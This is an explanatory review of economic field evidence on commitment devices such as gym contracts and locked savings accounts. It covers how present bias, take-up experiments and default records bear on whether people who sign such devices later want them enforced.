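# Field evidence on whether people who adopt commitment devices want them enforced later

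## What a commitment device is and when its user might want out

A commitment device is an arrangement by which a person restricts or penalises their own later choices. People use them to save money, to stop smoking or gambling, to exercise and to finish work on time. They sign up because they expect temptation later and want the arrangement to hold when it comes. Signing up does not show whether they will still want this once they are tempted, so economists have had to infer it from evidence such as broken contracts, revised choices and second sign-ups.

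Everyday commitment devices take many forms. A writer installs software that blocks distracting websites. A researcher promises three colleagues $1,000 each if she fails to finish a paper draft by 11:59 pm on Friday. Both examples come from a lecture by the Harvard economist Laibson (2018). *Commitment Contracts*, a review of the field by Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), gives the example of a saver who opens a separate bank account and labels it "Hawaiian Vacation".

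The blocker and the promise are hard devices, because a person who goes back on the plan loses access or money. The labelled account is soft, because only the discomfort of dipping into the holiday fund stops the saver from spending it on a sofa. A pledge to a spouse works similarly. Bryan and colleagues treat the difference as one of degree, from devices that remove an option to devices that attach only a slight psychological penalty to it. They note that soft devices seem to be more common than hard ones, although economic theory explains them poorly. Enforcement is mainly an issue for hard devices, because a label or a private pledge leaves little to enforce.

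Whether an arrangement is a commitment device depends on its user's motive as well as its terms. Someone who buys concert tickets months ahead has tied up money, but usually just to get a seat. In *Intertemporal Choice*, Ericson and Laibson (2018) give the example of a general who burns the bridge behind an army, cutting off its retreat to impress the enemy. Bryan and colleagues exclude both cases and count only arrangements that people enter to keep themselves to their own plans. This definition is hard to apply to locked savings accounts in developing countries, because people there often want one to protect money from a spouse, relatives or neighbours, and a bank cannot tell from its records which customers had that motive.

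Much of the field evidence concerns commitment contracts, which set a target and a penalty for missing it but offer no financial gain for meeting it. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) uses nearly this definition. Because the contract offers no such gain, a person who expects to follow their plans anyway has no reason to sign. Signing therefore looks like an admission of a self-control problem, though Carrera and colleagues doubt that it always is one.

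### Present bias, and how well people know their own

The usual explanation for wanting a commitment device is present bias, which means giving extra weight to costs and benefits that arrive now. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), illustrate it with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. On February 1, they suggest, virtually everyone would choose the seven hours. When April 1 comes, most people would put the work off and accept the extra hour. (They offer this as common observation, not as data.)

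In the standard model, a person at any given moment values a course of action as

U = u₀ + β(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …),

where u₀ is well-being now, the other terms are well-being in later periods, and β lies between 0 and 1. The full version has a second factor, δ, for ordinary impatience over long horizons, which over a few weeks is close enough to 1 to leave out. At β = 1 there is no present bias, and a lower β means more of it. The conflict arises because β shrinks all later moments by the same proportion. If both the effort and the reward lie in the future, β shrinks both and makes no difference to which is larger. If the effort falls today, β shrinks only the reward.

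Economists call people sophisticated if they correctly predict their own β, and naive if they underestimate their present bias. The symbol β̃ stands for the β that people expect of themselves. It equals β for a fully sophisticated person and 1 for a fully naive person, and lies between the two for someone who is partly naive.

Fully naive people see no need for a commitment device, because they expect to follow through on their plans without one. Fully sophisticated people choose one only if it will work. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2009), in *Futile Attempts at Self-Control*, therefore infer that, bad luck aside, failed attempts at commitment must come from people who know they have a self-control problem but underestimate it.

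People may want commitment devices for reasons other than present bias. In some models, people dislike having a temptation within reach even when they resist it. Bryan and colleagues describe a diner who orders the fish but would have preferred a menu without steak. Such a diner could value a device that doesn't change what they eat, and a researcher who looked only at behaviour would conclude that the device had no effect.

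### A gym contract, worked through

Take a gym member for whom a visit costs 8 in effort, felt on the day, and brings 10 in health, felt later. Her β is 0.5 and she believes that it is 0.7. (The numbers are not far-fetched: Carrera and colleagues estimated averages of 0.55 and 0.84 for members of an American gym.)

A week ahead, both the effort and the health benefit are in the future, and the benefit of 10 is greater than the effort of 8, so she plans to go. On the day, the effort counts in full but the benefit counts for only 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she would stay at home. She partly foresees this. She expects the benefit to count for 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is still less than 8, so she expects to skip unless something pushes her.

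She therefore signs a contract with a penalty of 2 for skipping, payable later. Going to the gym secures 12 in later benefits, the 10 in health plus the 2 she keeps. She expects these to count for 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 on the day, which is more than the effort of 8, so she sees no reason to stake more. When the day comes, they count for only 0.5 × 12 = 6, so she skips and pays the penalty. Researchers call this defaulting, which means failing to meet the terms and taking whatever penalty follows. She needed a penalty of at least 6, since 0.5 × 16 = 8 just matches the effort. If the penalty had hurt at once, as embarrassment does, 3 would have been enough, because β shrinks only what happens later.

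Most researchers judge this outcome by the long-run criterion, which uses the preferences people hold when all costs and benefits are still in the future. By that standard, the gym member ends at 0 without a contract and at −2 with the penalty of 2, and she would have ended at +2 with a penalty of 6. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe the criterion as what a fully informed person would wish now about their own future behaviour. Bryan and colleagues reply, in effect, that this is an assumption that is difficult to test.

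A penalty can make people keep every term of a contract without removing their wish to get out of it on the day. Under the contract with the penalty of 6, going is worth 5 − 8 = −3 to her on the day, and staying at home and paying is also worth −3. Staying at home without paying would be worth 0. If the gym called that morning and offered to cancel the contract, she would accept, although a week earlier she would have begged it not to.

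### Why a weak commitment can be worse than none

Heidhues and Kőszegi proved that the gym member's misfortune can arise more generally. In their model, a person can set up a deterrent against indulging in something harmful, but a stronger deterrent is harder to set up. For example, a gambler can put herself on the exclusion lists of all the casinos within a circle around her home. The wider the circle, the more trouble it takes to sign up and the further she must later drive to gamble. She chooses the smallest circle that she believes will stop her. If she overrates her future self-control even slightly, the circle is too small, and she makes the longer drive and gambles anyway.

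Surprisingly, short of full accuracy, people in this model with more accurate beliefs about themselves do worse, because they choose larger penalties that still fail. The gym example has the same pattern. Suppose the member always picks the smallest whole-number penalty she believes is sufficient, while her true β stays at 0.5.

| β she expects (β̃) | Penalty she picks | On the day | Result by the long-run criterion |
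|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | none | skips | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2 | skips and pays | −2 |
| 0.6 | 4 | skips and pays | −4 |
| 0.55 | 5 | skips and pays | −5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | goes | +2 |

Heidhues and Kőszegi conclude that teaching people about their taste for immediate gratification can make them worse off.

That conclusion holds only under special conditions, most of which they discuss. If only a few sizes of penalty are available, a person who is nearly right may round up to one that works. For instance, the gym member would also pick 6 with β̃ at 0.51. If the behaviour comes in degrees, as drinking and saving do, a penalty that is too small may still reduce the problem substantially. The person must also be certain of the wrong figure. If she thinks the true one is possible, a sufficient penalty becomes more attractive. In the gym example, where a larger penalty costs nothing to set up, even slight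 doubt would lead her to choose 6.

People may not be certain of their β, but John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, thinks their beliefs at least lean towards overconfidence. People who were unsure of their β but not overconfident would seldom sign up, would choose high penalties when they did, and would seldom default. In her savings experiment in the Philippines, clients chose low penalties, and 55 percent of them defaulted.

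Experience may not correct the error either. John points out that people may know from experience whether they can save unaided, but not how they will behave under a contract. In *Misinterpreting Yourself*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025) model a person who stubbornly underestimates an unwelcome motive and attributes the resulting behaviour to something else. After a run of missed visits, for example, the gym member may decide that she has had an unusually busy month. Such a person can learn to predict their own behaviour quite well, and so pass a test of sophistication, without ever identifying the real reason for it.

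### Bad days

Sometimes the month really was busy. Suppose that with probability q, a cold or a deadline raises the effort of a visit from 8 to 12. The health benefit is still 10, so the visit is not worth making that day, even for someone with no present bias.

Under the contract with the penalty of 6, the later benefits of going count for 8 on the day. That is below 12, so on a bad day she stays at home and pays 6. On a good day she goes and gains 2. By the long-run criterion the contract is worth, on average,

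2(1 − q) − 6q = 2 − 8q,

which is positive only if q is below 25 percent. With one bad day in ten she gains 1.2 per planned visit. With three in ten she loses 0.4.

An exemption for bad days would raise the value to 2(1 − q), which is an improvement if bad days ever occur. The planner, meaning the gym member at the time of signing, would have wanted that exemption as much as the person with the cold does. A stiffer penalty could not replace it. A penalty of 14 would get her to the gym on bad days too, but that would only reduce her loss on those days from 6 to 2. If she could not go at all, she would lose 14.

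An exemption needs proof. If her word were enough, she would claim a cold on good days too, because when the day comes she prefers staying home without paying to going. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, and John both build this problem into their models by assuming that the signer cannot make the contract depend on how hard the day turns out to be, for instance because nobody else can observe it.

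For this reason, even people who know themselves perfectly may be better off uncommitted. In Laibson's 2015 model, a person who knows their β is 0.7 has to do a task that takes $20 worth of time on average, and loses $5 for every day of delay. If the value of their time varies from day to day with a standard deviation of about $11.55, they prefer being free to procrastinate to having a binding deadline. Carrera and colleagues report a similar result for a single gym visit. If the cost of the visit is equally likely to take any value in a range, and exceeds the benefit at least 20 percent of the time, nobody with a β̃ of 0.8 or more wants any commitment contract.

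Overconfidence can instead lead people to sign. With three bad days in ten, someone who knew that she needed a penalty of 6 would turn that contract down. The gym member thinks that a penalty of 2 will be enough. She expects to gain 2 on seven days out of ten and lose 2 on the other three, an average gain of 0.8, so she signs. Then she skips on good and bad days and pays 2 every time. The same tendency appears in John's savings model. Among equally present-biased people who realise that they cannot save unaided, the more naive are more likely to sign because they think a smaller penalty will be enough. In Laibson's model, naivete reduces demand. The two results are compatible because Laibson's deadline binds completely, so an overconfident person sees less need for it, whereas John's savers choose the strength of their own penalty and can underestimate how large it must be.

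### Four reasons for wanting out

A person may ask to be released from a contract for any of several reasons, and the bank or gym may not be able to tell which one applies.

One reason a user might want out of a commitment device is a lapse, which is what the device exists to prevent. A lapse is a departure from a plan that the person wanted to prevent when making the plan. For example, a gym member who skips on a good day has lapsed.

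A change of circumstances, by contrast, involves new facts that would have led the person to plan differently had they known them. Ericson and Laibson mention a twisted ankle. Someone who plans to exercise but stays at home with a twisted ankle has not changed their preferences, since they wanted all along to exercise if fit.

Changes of this sort can even run mostly in one direction and so look like weakness of will. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, imagine a person who chooses a snack ahead of time. There is a 20 percent chance that, by the time they eat it, the person will have overeaten and will prefer the healthy snack by a margin of 5. Otherwise they will prefer the unhealthy one by a margin of 1. The healthy snack is the better choice in advance, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. Yet on four days out of five the person would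 switch to the unhealthy snack if given the chance, even without present bias. In the version published in 2026, Strack and Taubinsky prove that, for a broad class of preferences, such data rule out time consistency only when people always reverse their ranking of some pair of options, which is rare.

The original choice may also have been a mistake. Bryan and colleagues describe a runner, Rachel, who agrees to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks on a ten-mile training run. Before setting out, she believes the run is worth the pain, but during it she no longer does. If present bias explains the change, her first judgment was right. But she has better information about how the run feels while she is running, and since people forget pain, she may have underestimated it beforehand. Her two choices alone can't show which judgment is right. One school of economists, which Bryan and colleagues associate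 with Gul and Pesendorfer, avoids the problem by treating both choices as correct in their circumstances and counting the commitment as an improvement because it came first. That conclusion seems hasty if she misjudged the run.

People also sign up because of more ordinary mistakes. Carrera and colleagues observe that contracts are hard to value, and that some people like saying yes to an offer or feel pressure to accept. These errors inflate sign-up even when they are equally likely in either direction. If 5 percent of people want a contract and 10 percent of people pick the wrong option by accident, 14 percent sign. About two thirds of those signers never wanted the contract, and they are correcting an error when they ask to leave.

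Finally, people's preferences can change permanently. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems should deal with shifting human preferences, distinguishes reversals that come as the moment of choice approaches from changes over a lifetime and changes that come from acting on a preference. According to the paper, choices most often reshape preferences that were weak or uncertain. Suppose the gym member takes up climbing and now values a gym visit at 7 instead of 10. The visit is no longer worth 8 in effort, whether the member decides on the day, a week ahead or a year ahead. In a lapse, by contrast, the member wants to skip today's visit but still wants the contract to bind next month.

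The long-run criterion supports enforcement against a lapse and release after a change of circumstances, because both match what the planner wanted. It gives much less guidance on mistakes and lasting changes, because the planner's judgement is then in dispute or out of date, and appealing to what the planner wanted assumes that this judgement should decide.

### What researchers can measure

Field studies rarely observe the reason itself. They rely on five measures of whether people want enforcement, and each has a blind spot.

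1. Default is the easiest to count, but it mixes lapses with bad days, and John warns against equating completion with welfare, since people who miss a target may have gained from trying.
2. Revision is a change to an earlier choice, made when someone lets the person reopen it. It can miss the role of new information, as the snack example shows.
3. Renewed demand means signing again after experience of the device. It can miss a failure to learn: a gym member who still believes that her β is 0.7 will sign for another penalty of 2 and lose that as well.
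4. Stated satisfaction depends on when the researcher asks, because the same contract can be unwelcome on the morning of the visit and welcome a week before, and people may misread their own motives in the way that Heidhues and colleagues describe.
5. Estimated welfare puts a number on the gain or loss, but it can miss whatever its criterion leaves out. Judged by the preferences of the day instead of the long-run criterion, the gym contract with the penalty of 6 goes from a gain of 2 to a loss of 3.

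## Take-up experiments: who accepts a commitment and why

Signing up for a commitment device does not always mean admitting a self-control problem, so enforcing it may not give people what they asked for. Acceptance depends heavily on the offer. Carrera and colleagues tabulated 33 studies of take-up, the share of people offered a device who accept it, and the rates ranged from below 10 percent in trials in Malawi and Pakistan to 93 percent for an offer of infrequent payments in Kenya.

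On average, people accept less often when they stand to lose their own money.

| What people stood to lose | Take-up, contracts with a penalty | Take-up, devices that remove options |
|---|---|---|
| Their own money | 22% | 42% |
| Money or goods from the researchers | 47% | 63% |
| Something else, such as course grades | 42% | 43% |
| All studies | 37% | 45% |

People may think harder when the money is theirs, or they may have less of it to spare. The studies also differ in country, behaviour and length, so the averages don't show which explanation is right. Carrera and colleagues found that 17 of the 33 papers mention that something other than self-control, such as confusion or social pressure, might have affected acceptance, but only eight discuss the possibility in depth.

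### Why theory predicts few takers

Laibson started from the opposite puzzle, that hardly anyone buys commitment outside experiments. The little that exists tends to involve behavioural economists or their students. For example, Dean Karlan, who co-wrote the review by Bryan and colleagues, founded stickK, a company that offers commitment contracts, with Ian Ayres and a Yale business student.

Part of Laibson's explanation is the value of flexibility, which the earlier example of the $20 task illustrates. According to his formulas, a person facing that task who knows that their β is 0.7 wants a deadline only if each day of delay costs between about $11 and $37. Below that range, they would rather wait for a quiet day and put up with some procrastination. Above it, they expect to do the task at once and need no deadline. For someone who believes that their β is 0.85, the range shrinks to about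 $15 to $27.

The gains are also small. Even at the most favourable cost of delay, the deadline in this example is worth only about $2 to a person who knows their own β. Laibson's rough estimate of the cost of setting up a commitment contract, including the hassle, is $5, which is enough to eliminate the demand. He accepts that people may take up free devices, and experimenters nearly always offer theirs free. High take-up in an experiment therefore doesn't refute the model, but it is weak evidence of what people would buy.

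Carrera and colleagues proved that their similar result for a single gym visit can hold even if some costs in the range are more likely than others. Roughly, nobody should want a penalty of any size if bad days are at least as common as days on which the person expects to skip a visit worth making, and if some of the bad days are more than slightly bad. Under this much uncertainty, people who expect more present bias of themselves should like contracts less, because they expect to skip more often and incur the penalty. So a person who learns how weak their self-control is should lose interest in signing, the opposite of what the usual reading of take-up implies.

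### The gym experiment

Carrera and colleagues tested these ideas on 1,248 members of a fitness centre in a large city in the American Midwest. In an online survey, members chose between receiving $80 regardless of how often they went to the gym and receiving $80 only if they went on at least 12 days in the next four weeks. The conditional payment could never be worth more than the unconditional one, which made it a commitment contract. Most members also answered the same question with thresholds of 8 and 16 days. The researchers drew one of each member's survey answers at random and acted on it, though they rarely drew one about these contracts.

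Members had averaged 6.9 visits over the previous four weeks, so 12 was an ambitious target for most. Even so, 49 percent accepted the 12-visit contract, compared with 64 percent for the 8-visit contract and 32 percent for the 16-visit contract.

The contract also changed behaviour. In the last of three waves, the researchers gave some members the 12-visit incentive at random, whether or not they had chosen it over the sure $80. It added about 3.5 visits among members who had wanted it and about 4.0 among those who had turned it down, so the members who accepted the contract were not the ones it affected most. Of those who took it up, 35 percent still missed the target.

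The experiment also included unusual contracts that rewarded members for going to the gym less. Members chose between a sure $80 and $80 that they would get only if they went on fewer than 8, 12 or 16 days. Between 27 and 34 percent chose the conditional payment.

| Threshold | Accepted "more" contract | Accepted "fewer" contract | Accepted "fewer", among those who accepted "more" | Accepted "more", among those who accepted "fewer" |
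|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 visits | 64% | 34% | 47% | 89% |
| 12 visits | 49% | 31% | 43% | 67% |
| 16 visits | 32% | 27% | 43% | 50% |

At the 12-visit threshold, about 21 percent of members accepted both the contract for at least 12 visits and the one for at most 11. Another 28 percent accepted only the contract for more visits, 10 percent only the one for fewer, and 41 percent neither. A few members may have had good reasons to cut down on exercise, but nobody can plan to meet both targets. Members who accepted one contract were also more likely to accept the other, when they should have been less likely to if the contracts had served two distinct goals.

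Carrera and colleagues found that members did not accept "fewer" contracts only because they were inattentive or would have met the terms anyway. Members who expected to make many visits rated their chances of meeting the terms higher under the "more" contract and lower under the "fewer" contract, so they had evidently noticed the difference. Only 3.5 percent failed a test of attention. When the researchers dropped everyone who had failed a check or picked an obviously inferior option, acceptance of the "fewer" contracts fell from 31 to 30 percent. Members who expected to exceed the limit by two or four visits accepted a "fewer" contract almost as often as everyone else.

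### What happened when members learned about their overoptimism

Without any payment, gym members in the experiment expected to go 11.5 times in four weeks but went 7.2 times. Before asking about contracts, the researchers showed a random half of the first wave a graph of their visits over the past 20 weeks. Seeing the graph had no effect on forecasts or on take-up.

In the later waves, members in the information group also had to estimate their average attendance from the graph, and they read that earlier participants had overestimated their own attendance by about one visit a week. This version lowered members' forecasts and reduced take-up of the "more" contracts by 8 percentage points, compared with an average take-up of 52 percent among members who received no information. The theory predicts this drop, because members who are less sure of reaching the target should be less willing to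 stake $80 on it.

A separate part of the survey shows that these members still cared about going to the gym. Members said how often they would go if the researchers paid them a given sum per visit, and how much guaranteed money they would give up for that deal. At $1 a visit, they expected to go about 12.9 times and earn $12.90, yet on average they valued the deal at $18.30. A person interested only in the money would not value the deal at more than they expected to earn, so the excess is what members would pay for being pushed to go.

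Carrera and colleagues call this excess the behaviour change premium. Because some of it may reflect a habit of saying yes to any offer, they prefer an estimate that leaves out the $1 deal. By that estimate, members would pay $1.78 for each extra visit that a payment led them to make.

The fuller information roughly tripled the premium, although the estimate is imprecise. Better-informed members thus placed more value on being pushed to exercise but signed fewer contracts. A member whose premium was one standard deviation higher was only about 3 percentage points more likely to accept a contract. Members who were more overoptimistic about their attendance were also more likely to sign. The average member did want to behave differently, but signing was a poor guide to which members wanted this. Refusing was no better a guide, since some who refused may have correctly expected to miss the target.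 Carrera and colleagues estimate that signing left people worse off on average.

### How random mistakes turn into demand

In the earlier example, a true demand of 5 percent and an error rate of 10 percent produced a take-up of 14 percent. Errors raised take-up because 95 of every 100 people could accept by mistake, while only 5 could decline by mistake.

Mistakes alone cannot explain the gym results. If true demand were 50 percent, errors in the two directions would balance, and a 10 percent error rate would hardly change take-up. For a true demand of 5 percent to produce a take-up of 49 percent, nearly half of all choices would have to be mistakes, which means members would be choosing almost at random. Members who passed tests of attention and arithmetic surely made fewer mistakes than that.

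Carrera and colleagues therefore use a model in which mistakes depend on how bad the contract is and on who is choosing. A person acts as if the contract were worth

V̂ = V + σε,

where V is its value by the person's own forecasts, ε is a random error that averages zero, and σ is the typical size of that person's errors. The person accepts if V̂ is above zero. Suppose that both a "more" and a "fewer" contract are really worth −$5 to everyone, and that errors follow a bell curve. Someone whose errors are typically around $2 will almost never accept either one. Someone whose errors are around $20 will accept each about 40 percent of the time.

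If half the members are of each kind, about 20 percent accept each contract although nobody wants it. But among people who accept one contract, about 40 percent accept the other, because nearly all of them belong to the error-prone half. The gym data show the same pattern. A tendency to say yes, or a belief that researchers would only offer something worthwhile, would also produce this pattern, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations from miscalculation.

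At 12 visits, 49 percent of members accepted the "more" contract, 18 points more than accepted the "fewer" contract. If mistakes and politeness inflated both figures equally, and nobody really wanted to go less, then at least 18 percent of members really wanted to be bound. Equal inflation is doubtful, because a member who expects to go 12 times anyway risks little by accepting the "more" contract, so a small error is enough to make them accept it. Carrera and colleagues also found no sign that members who accepted only the "more" contract had a higher behaviour change premium than the rest.

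They also warn that the result may not apply in every setting. Some experiments in poor countries involve stakes that matter much more to participants, and people may make fewer mistakes when more depends on the answer. On the other hand, most gym members in this study were students or staff, nearly half held an advanced degree, and 95 percent answered two arithmetic questions correctly. If these members had trouble valuing a contract, other people probably do too.

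Few studies have asked people twice whether they want a commitment, though this is a direct way to find out whether the wish is settled. Suchy and Toussaert (2024), in *How Robust is Commitment Demand?*, reviewed more than 50 studies and noticed that take-up tends to be highest when people rank their options, lower when they choose directly and lowest when they name a price. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this pattern to the method of asking.

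Suchy and Toussaert planned an experiment in which about 200 people would consider a five-day diet that limits meat and carbohydrates, and judge seven versions of a food-ordering site that differ only in the range of meals they display. Preferring a narrower range counts as demand for commitment, but participants can also prefer a wider range or be indifferent. They rank the versions, put prices on them and choose between pairs, then repeat all three tasks. If many people changed their preferences between the two rounds, their first acceptance could hardly count as a considered request for enforcement. Suchy and Toussaert scheduled the experiment for November 2024 and list it as completed, but their registry entry gave no results when they last updated it in August 2025.

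### Signs that some of the demand is genuine

In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) had people allocate work over time and make similar decisions about money. Choices about money showed very little inconsistency, while choices about work showed considerably more present bias. People with more present bias in their work decisions were more likely to want a binding commitment device. There would be no such link if people accepted commitment only by mistake.

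Some participants in that experiment may have had other motives for accepting the commitment. According to Carrera and colleagues, 33 percent of participants counted as present-biased in their work decisions, but 59 percent accepted the commitment, so at least 26 percent accepted it without showing the problem it was meant to solve. Demand also dropped substantially when the commitment had even a small price, which is consistent with Laibson's model.

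Results from other experiments are mixed on whether people with present bias are more likely to accept a commitment. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), who offered locked savings accounts in the Philippines, found this link among women when they measured present bias with money, but not with rice or ice cream. They found no link among men. In a food-delivery study by Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2019), people who made inconsistent choices were less likely to want commitment. Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015) found a positive link among data-entry workers, but only after the workers had gained experience with the contracts.

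Some people accept a commitment out of politeness or confusion, so counting how many accept can overstate demand. To address this, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits to a Commitment Savings Account?*, tested whether a stricter commitment attracts more money. Politeness or confusion gives people no reason to deposit more when the penalty rises. People who have no present bias, or don't know they have it, should deposit less, because a penalty can only hurt them if they need the money early. Higher penalties should therefore appeal only to people who expect to be tempted.

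In the first of two experiments, 495 American adults decided how to divide $50, $100 or $500 between two accounts, and a lottery determined which sum they received. They could withdraw from the "Freedom Account" at almost any time. The "Goal Account" restricted withdrawals until a date they chose, up to a year ahead. Each person saw only one version of the Goal Account, so nobody could tell that the researchers were varying the penalty for early withdrawal.

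When both accounts paid 22 percent interest, participants put 39 percent of the money in the Goal Account if the penalty for early withdrawal was 10 percent, 45 percent if the penalty was 20 percent, and 56 percent if early withdrawal was banned. The difference between the two penalties could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the ban and either penalty was statistically significant. Replacing the 10 percent penalty with a ban increased deposits in the account about as much as raising its interest rate by one percentage point.

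This fits the earlier point that people who know their own weakness choose a device only if they expect it to work. They won't deposit money they expect to withdraw early at a penalty, so a stronger penalty lets them lock up more.

The pattern disappeared when the Goal Account paid 23 percent. It then drew roughly 60 percent of the money whatever the penalty. Beshears and colleagues infer that the higher rate attracted people who wanted the interest but disliked the restrictions, and that when the account was stricter, these people deposited less while people who wanted to be bound deposited more, so the total barely changed. A bank that offered a bonus for locking money away could not tell from the deposits which customers wanted the restrictions.

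The second experiment, with 550 new participants, repeated the main result. People put 46 percent of their money into the restricted account when it had a 10 percent penalty, and 54 percent when it had a ban. When people could use both restricted accounts, they put 34 percent of their money into the one with the ban and 16 percent into the one with the penalty.

Beshears and colleagues also tried a version with what they called a safety valve. It prohibited early withdrawals except in a financial emergency, and the depositor was the only judge of whether there was one. This should have been the best of both worlds for people who fear temptation and real emergencies alike. Yet it attracted only 45 percent of the money, less than the 54 percent for the outright ban. (The difference becomes less certain after adjustment for participants' characteristics.)

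The likely reason is that people can claim an excuse they don't have, as the gym member could with a cold, and the participants seem to have expected that they might do so. Of all the take-up results, this one comes closest to showing that people want enforcement and not just a contract, because they turned down an easy way out when they signed.

The result has limits. The money was a windfall, the interest rates were far above what banks pay, and no one could lock money away for more than a year. The percentages are shares of money, so they don't measure how many people wanted a stricter account. The researchers also acknowledge that people who resist temptation but find resisting unpleasant would make the same choices.

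### Penalties added to loans and savings plans in Pakistan

Participants in these American experiments staked money that the researchers had given them. In *Demand for Commitment in Credit and Saving Contracts*, Afzal, d'Adda and colleagues (2024) offered contracts involving people's own money to nearly 3,200 current and former clients of a microfinance lender in Pakistan. Both the credit and saving contracts committed clients to a fixed schedule of regular instalments, but clients received a lump sum at the start of the credit contract and at the end of the saving contract.

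About 30 percent accepted the credit contracts and 8 percent the saving contracts. Some clients accepted saving contracts that returned less than they had paid in, while others turned down subsidised loans. Of the clients who received both kinds of offer and accepted at least one, 46 percent also accepted another. Afzal and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of holding on to cash. A person who can't build up a lump sum alone may accept a payment schedule that provides one, whether at the start or the end.

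That is a demand for commitment in a broad sense, but it need not come from present bias. As with locked savings accounts, some clients may want to keep money from relatives, and a loan also appeals because it provides money immediately. The design shows that clients value the schedule, but not which of these problems it solves for them.

The researchers then varied the terms at random to see whether clients wanted more commitment than the schedule already gave them. Some contracts added a penalty for missing an instalment, some let the client postpone one, and some came with reminders to the client or the client's family. On average, extra commitment features made the credit contracts less attractive, especially when a penalty was combined with reminders to the family. The researchers detected no difference in average take-up between saving contracts with and without the added terms.

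This is compatible with the American finding that stricter accounts attract more money, because the two groups faced different choices. The Pakistani clients were choosing how much to add to a schedule that already bound them, whereas the Americans' alternative was an account with almost no restrictions. The Pakistani clients were also risking their own money on incomes that may have been hard to predict, and Laibson and Carrera and colleagues would expect little interest in penalties in that situation.

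Some subgroups differed from the average. Clients with little financial discipline did value a penalty on saving contracts, provided that it came with reminders to pay. Clients with more discipline liked the option to postpone a loan instalment, but again only if they themselves received reminders. Because these are subgroup results from an experiment with many combinations of terms, they are weaker evidence than the averages. Still, Afzal and colleagues plausibly suggest that less disciplined clients knew a penalty would help them save but feared having to pay it because they had forgotten an instalment.

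## Account and contract records: how often people break their commitments

The Pakistani clients who feared having to pay a penalty had good reason. In many of the studies that followed people after they signed up, fewer than half kept their commitments. The same studies often report sizable average gains, because a successful minority can save enough to raise the average for the whole group.

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, offered a locked savings account to 710 current and former clients of a rural bank in the Philippines, and 202 of them (28 percent) opened one. Each client chose either a date or a savings target and could not withdraw money until they reached it. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one. Clients had to deposit 100 pesos (about $2) to open the account, but nothing after that. They could arrange automatic transfers from another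 account, but only two did, and many said they did not use their other account regularly enough.

A year later, people who had received the offer had increased their savings at the bank by an average of 411 pesos more than a control group, a gain equal to 81 percent of their earlier savings. This estimate is imprecise, and the average advantage over a third group, whom marketers had visited only to encourage ordinary saving, could be due to chance. The evidence is firmer on how many people saved more. Those who received the offer were 10 percentage points more likely than the control group to raise their savings by over a fifth, and 6 points more likely than the third group.

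Half of the account holders never added to their opening balance of 100 pesos. Yet if the offer affected only the people who opened an account, it raised their savings by an average of 1,715 pesos. Most of that gain probably came from those who kept depositing.

The other half may not have broken a commitment. The 140 clients who chose a date had promised only to leave their money alone until then, and the bank enforced that automatically, so those who deposited nothing more still kept to the terms. If the 62 clients with a savings target stopped depositing before they reached it, the bank kept holding their money. Only six had reached their target after a year.

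The contract allowed early withdrawal for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the bank's area, but the client had to bring a hospital bill, a death certificate or a document from a local official. Nobody withdrew money on these grounds in the first six months. Clients with a savings target could also have cheated by borrowing the missing amount for five minutes, but Ashraf and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had. Clients may have been content to have the bank hold them to the rules, but half of the accounts held only 100 pesos, so many clients had little reason to collect the paperwork.

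The same doubt applies to what clients did when their accounts matured. By the end of the year, 110 date-based accounts had reached their date, and clients rolled over the savings in 109 of them. This is weak evidence of commitment because leaving a balance of about $2 in place takes no resolve. The six clients who reached a target are better evidence, though they are very few. All six put the money into a new locked account, even though some had up to 10,000 pesos, enough to earn more interest in an ordinary time deposit.

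### A savings contract with self-chosen penalties

John tested a contract that did require deposits. Her team interviewed 913 people, 94 percent of them women, door to door in low- and middle-income areas near two branches of another Philippine bank. About a week later, marketers visited and helped them draw up a savings plan for a coming expense, such as school fees or house repairs. The marketers also offered everyone a free ordinary account containing 100 pesos. The typical plan was to save 2,400 pesos, slightly more than a week's household income, in weekly instalments of 150 pesos over four and a half months. Participants did not know they were in an experiment.

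Half of the sample, chosen at random, was offered an instalment account that made the plan binding. A quarter was offered a locked account with the same terms as the one Ashraf and colleagues designed, and the last quarter received no further offer.

If instalment clients fell three payments behind, the bank closed the account, gave a penalty to charity and returned the rest. Clients chose the penalty when they signed, with a minimum of 150 pesos for goals below 2,500 pesos and 250 pesos for larger goals. The opening deposit was at least as large as the minimum penalty, so the bank could always collect the minimum.

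Clients could be two payments behind at any time and could pay ahead in good weeks. They could also close the account without penalty after a medical emergency, a death in the family, a relocation or a natural disaster. As with the earlier account, nobody used this exemption within six months.

Of the 423 people offered an instalment account, 114 (27 percent) opened one, and 80 percent of these clients chose the minimum penalty. Fifty-one clients made every payment, and 63 defaulted, typically losing between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. The locked account had a higher take-up, at 42 percent, but 79 percent of its users deposited nothing after the opening balance.

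### Bad luck or a bad choice of contract

Some of the 63 defaulters may have signed a sensible contract and then had bad luck, while others may have signed one that was never going to work. John tries to tell these cases apart by looking at when clients stopped paying. If emergencies caused the defaults, and an emergency is equally likely in any week, about the same share of the remaining clients should drop out at each instalment.

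Most of the 63 defaulters dropped out early. Thirty-five paid nothing after the opening deposit, another eight stopped after one more instalment, and only ten got past the fifth.

After the savings plans ended, John's team asked people about 17 kinds of emergency, including illness, job loss and flood damage. Based on the answers, about 2.8 percent of people had an emergency in a given week. At that rate, an emergency would have made about three of the 114 clients stop right after the opening deposit. If we also count clients who would have had an emergency at any point in the next three weeks, the figure rises to about nine, still far fewer than the 35 who stopped.

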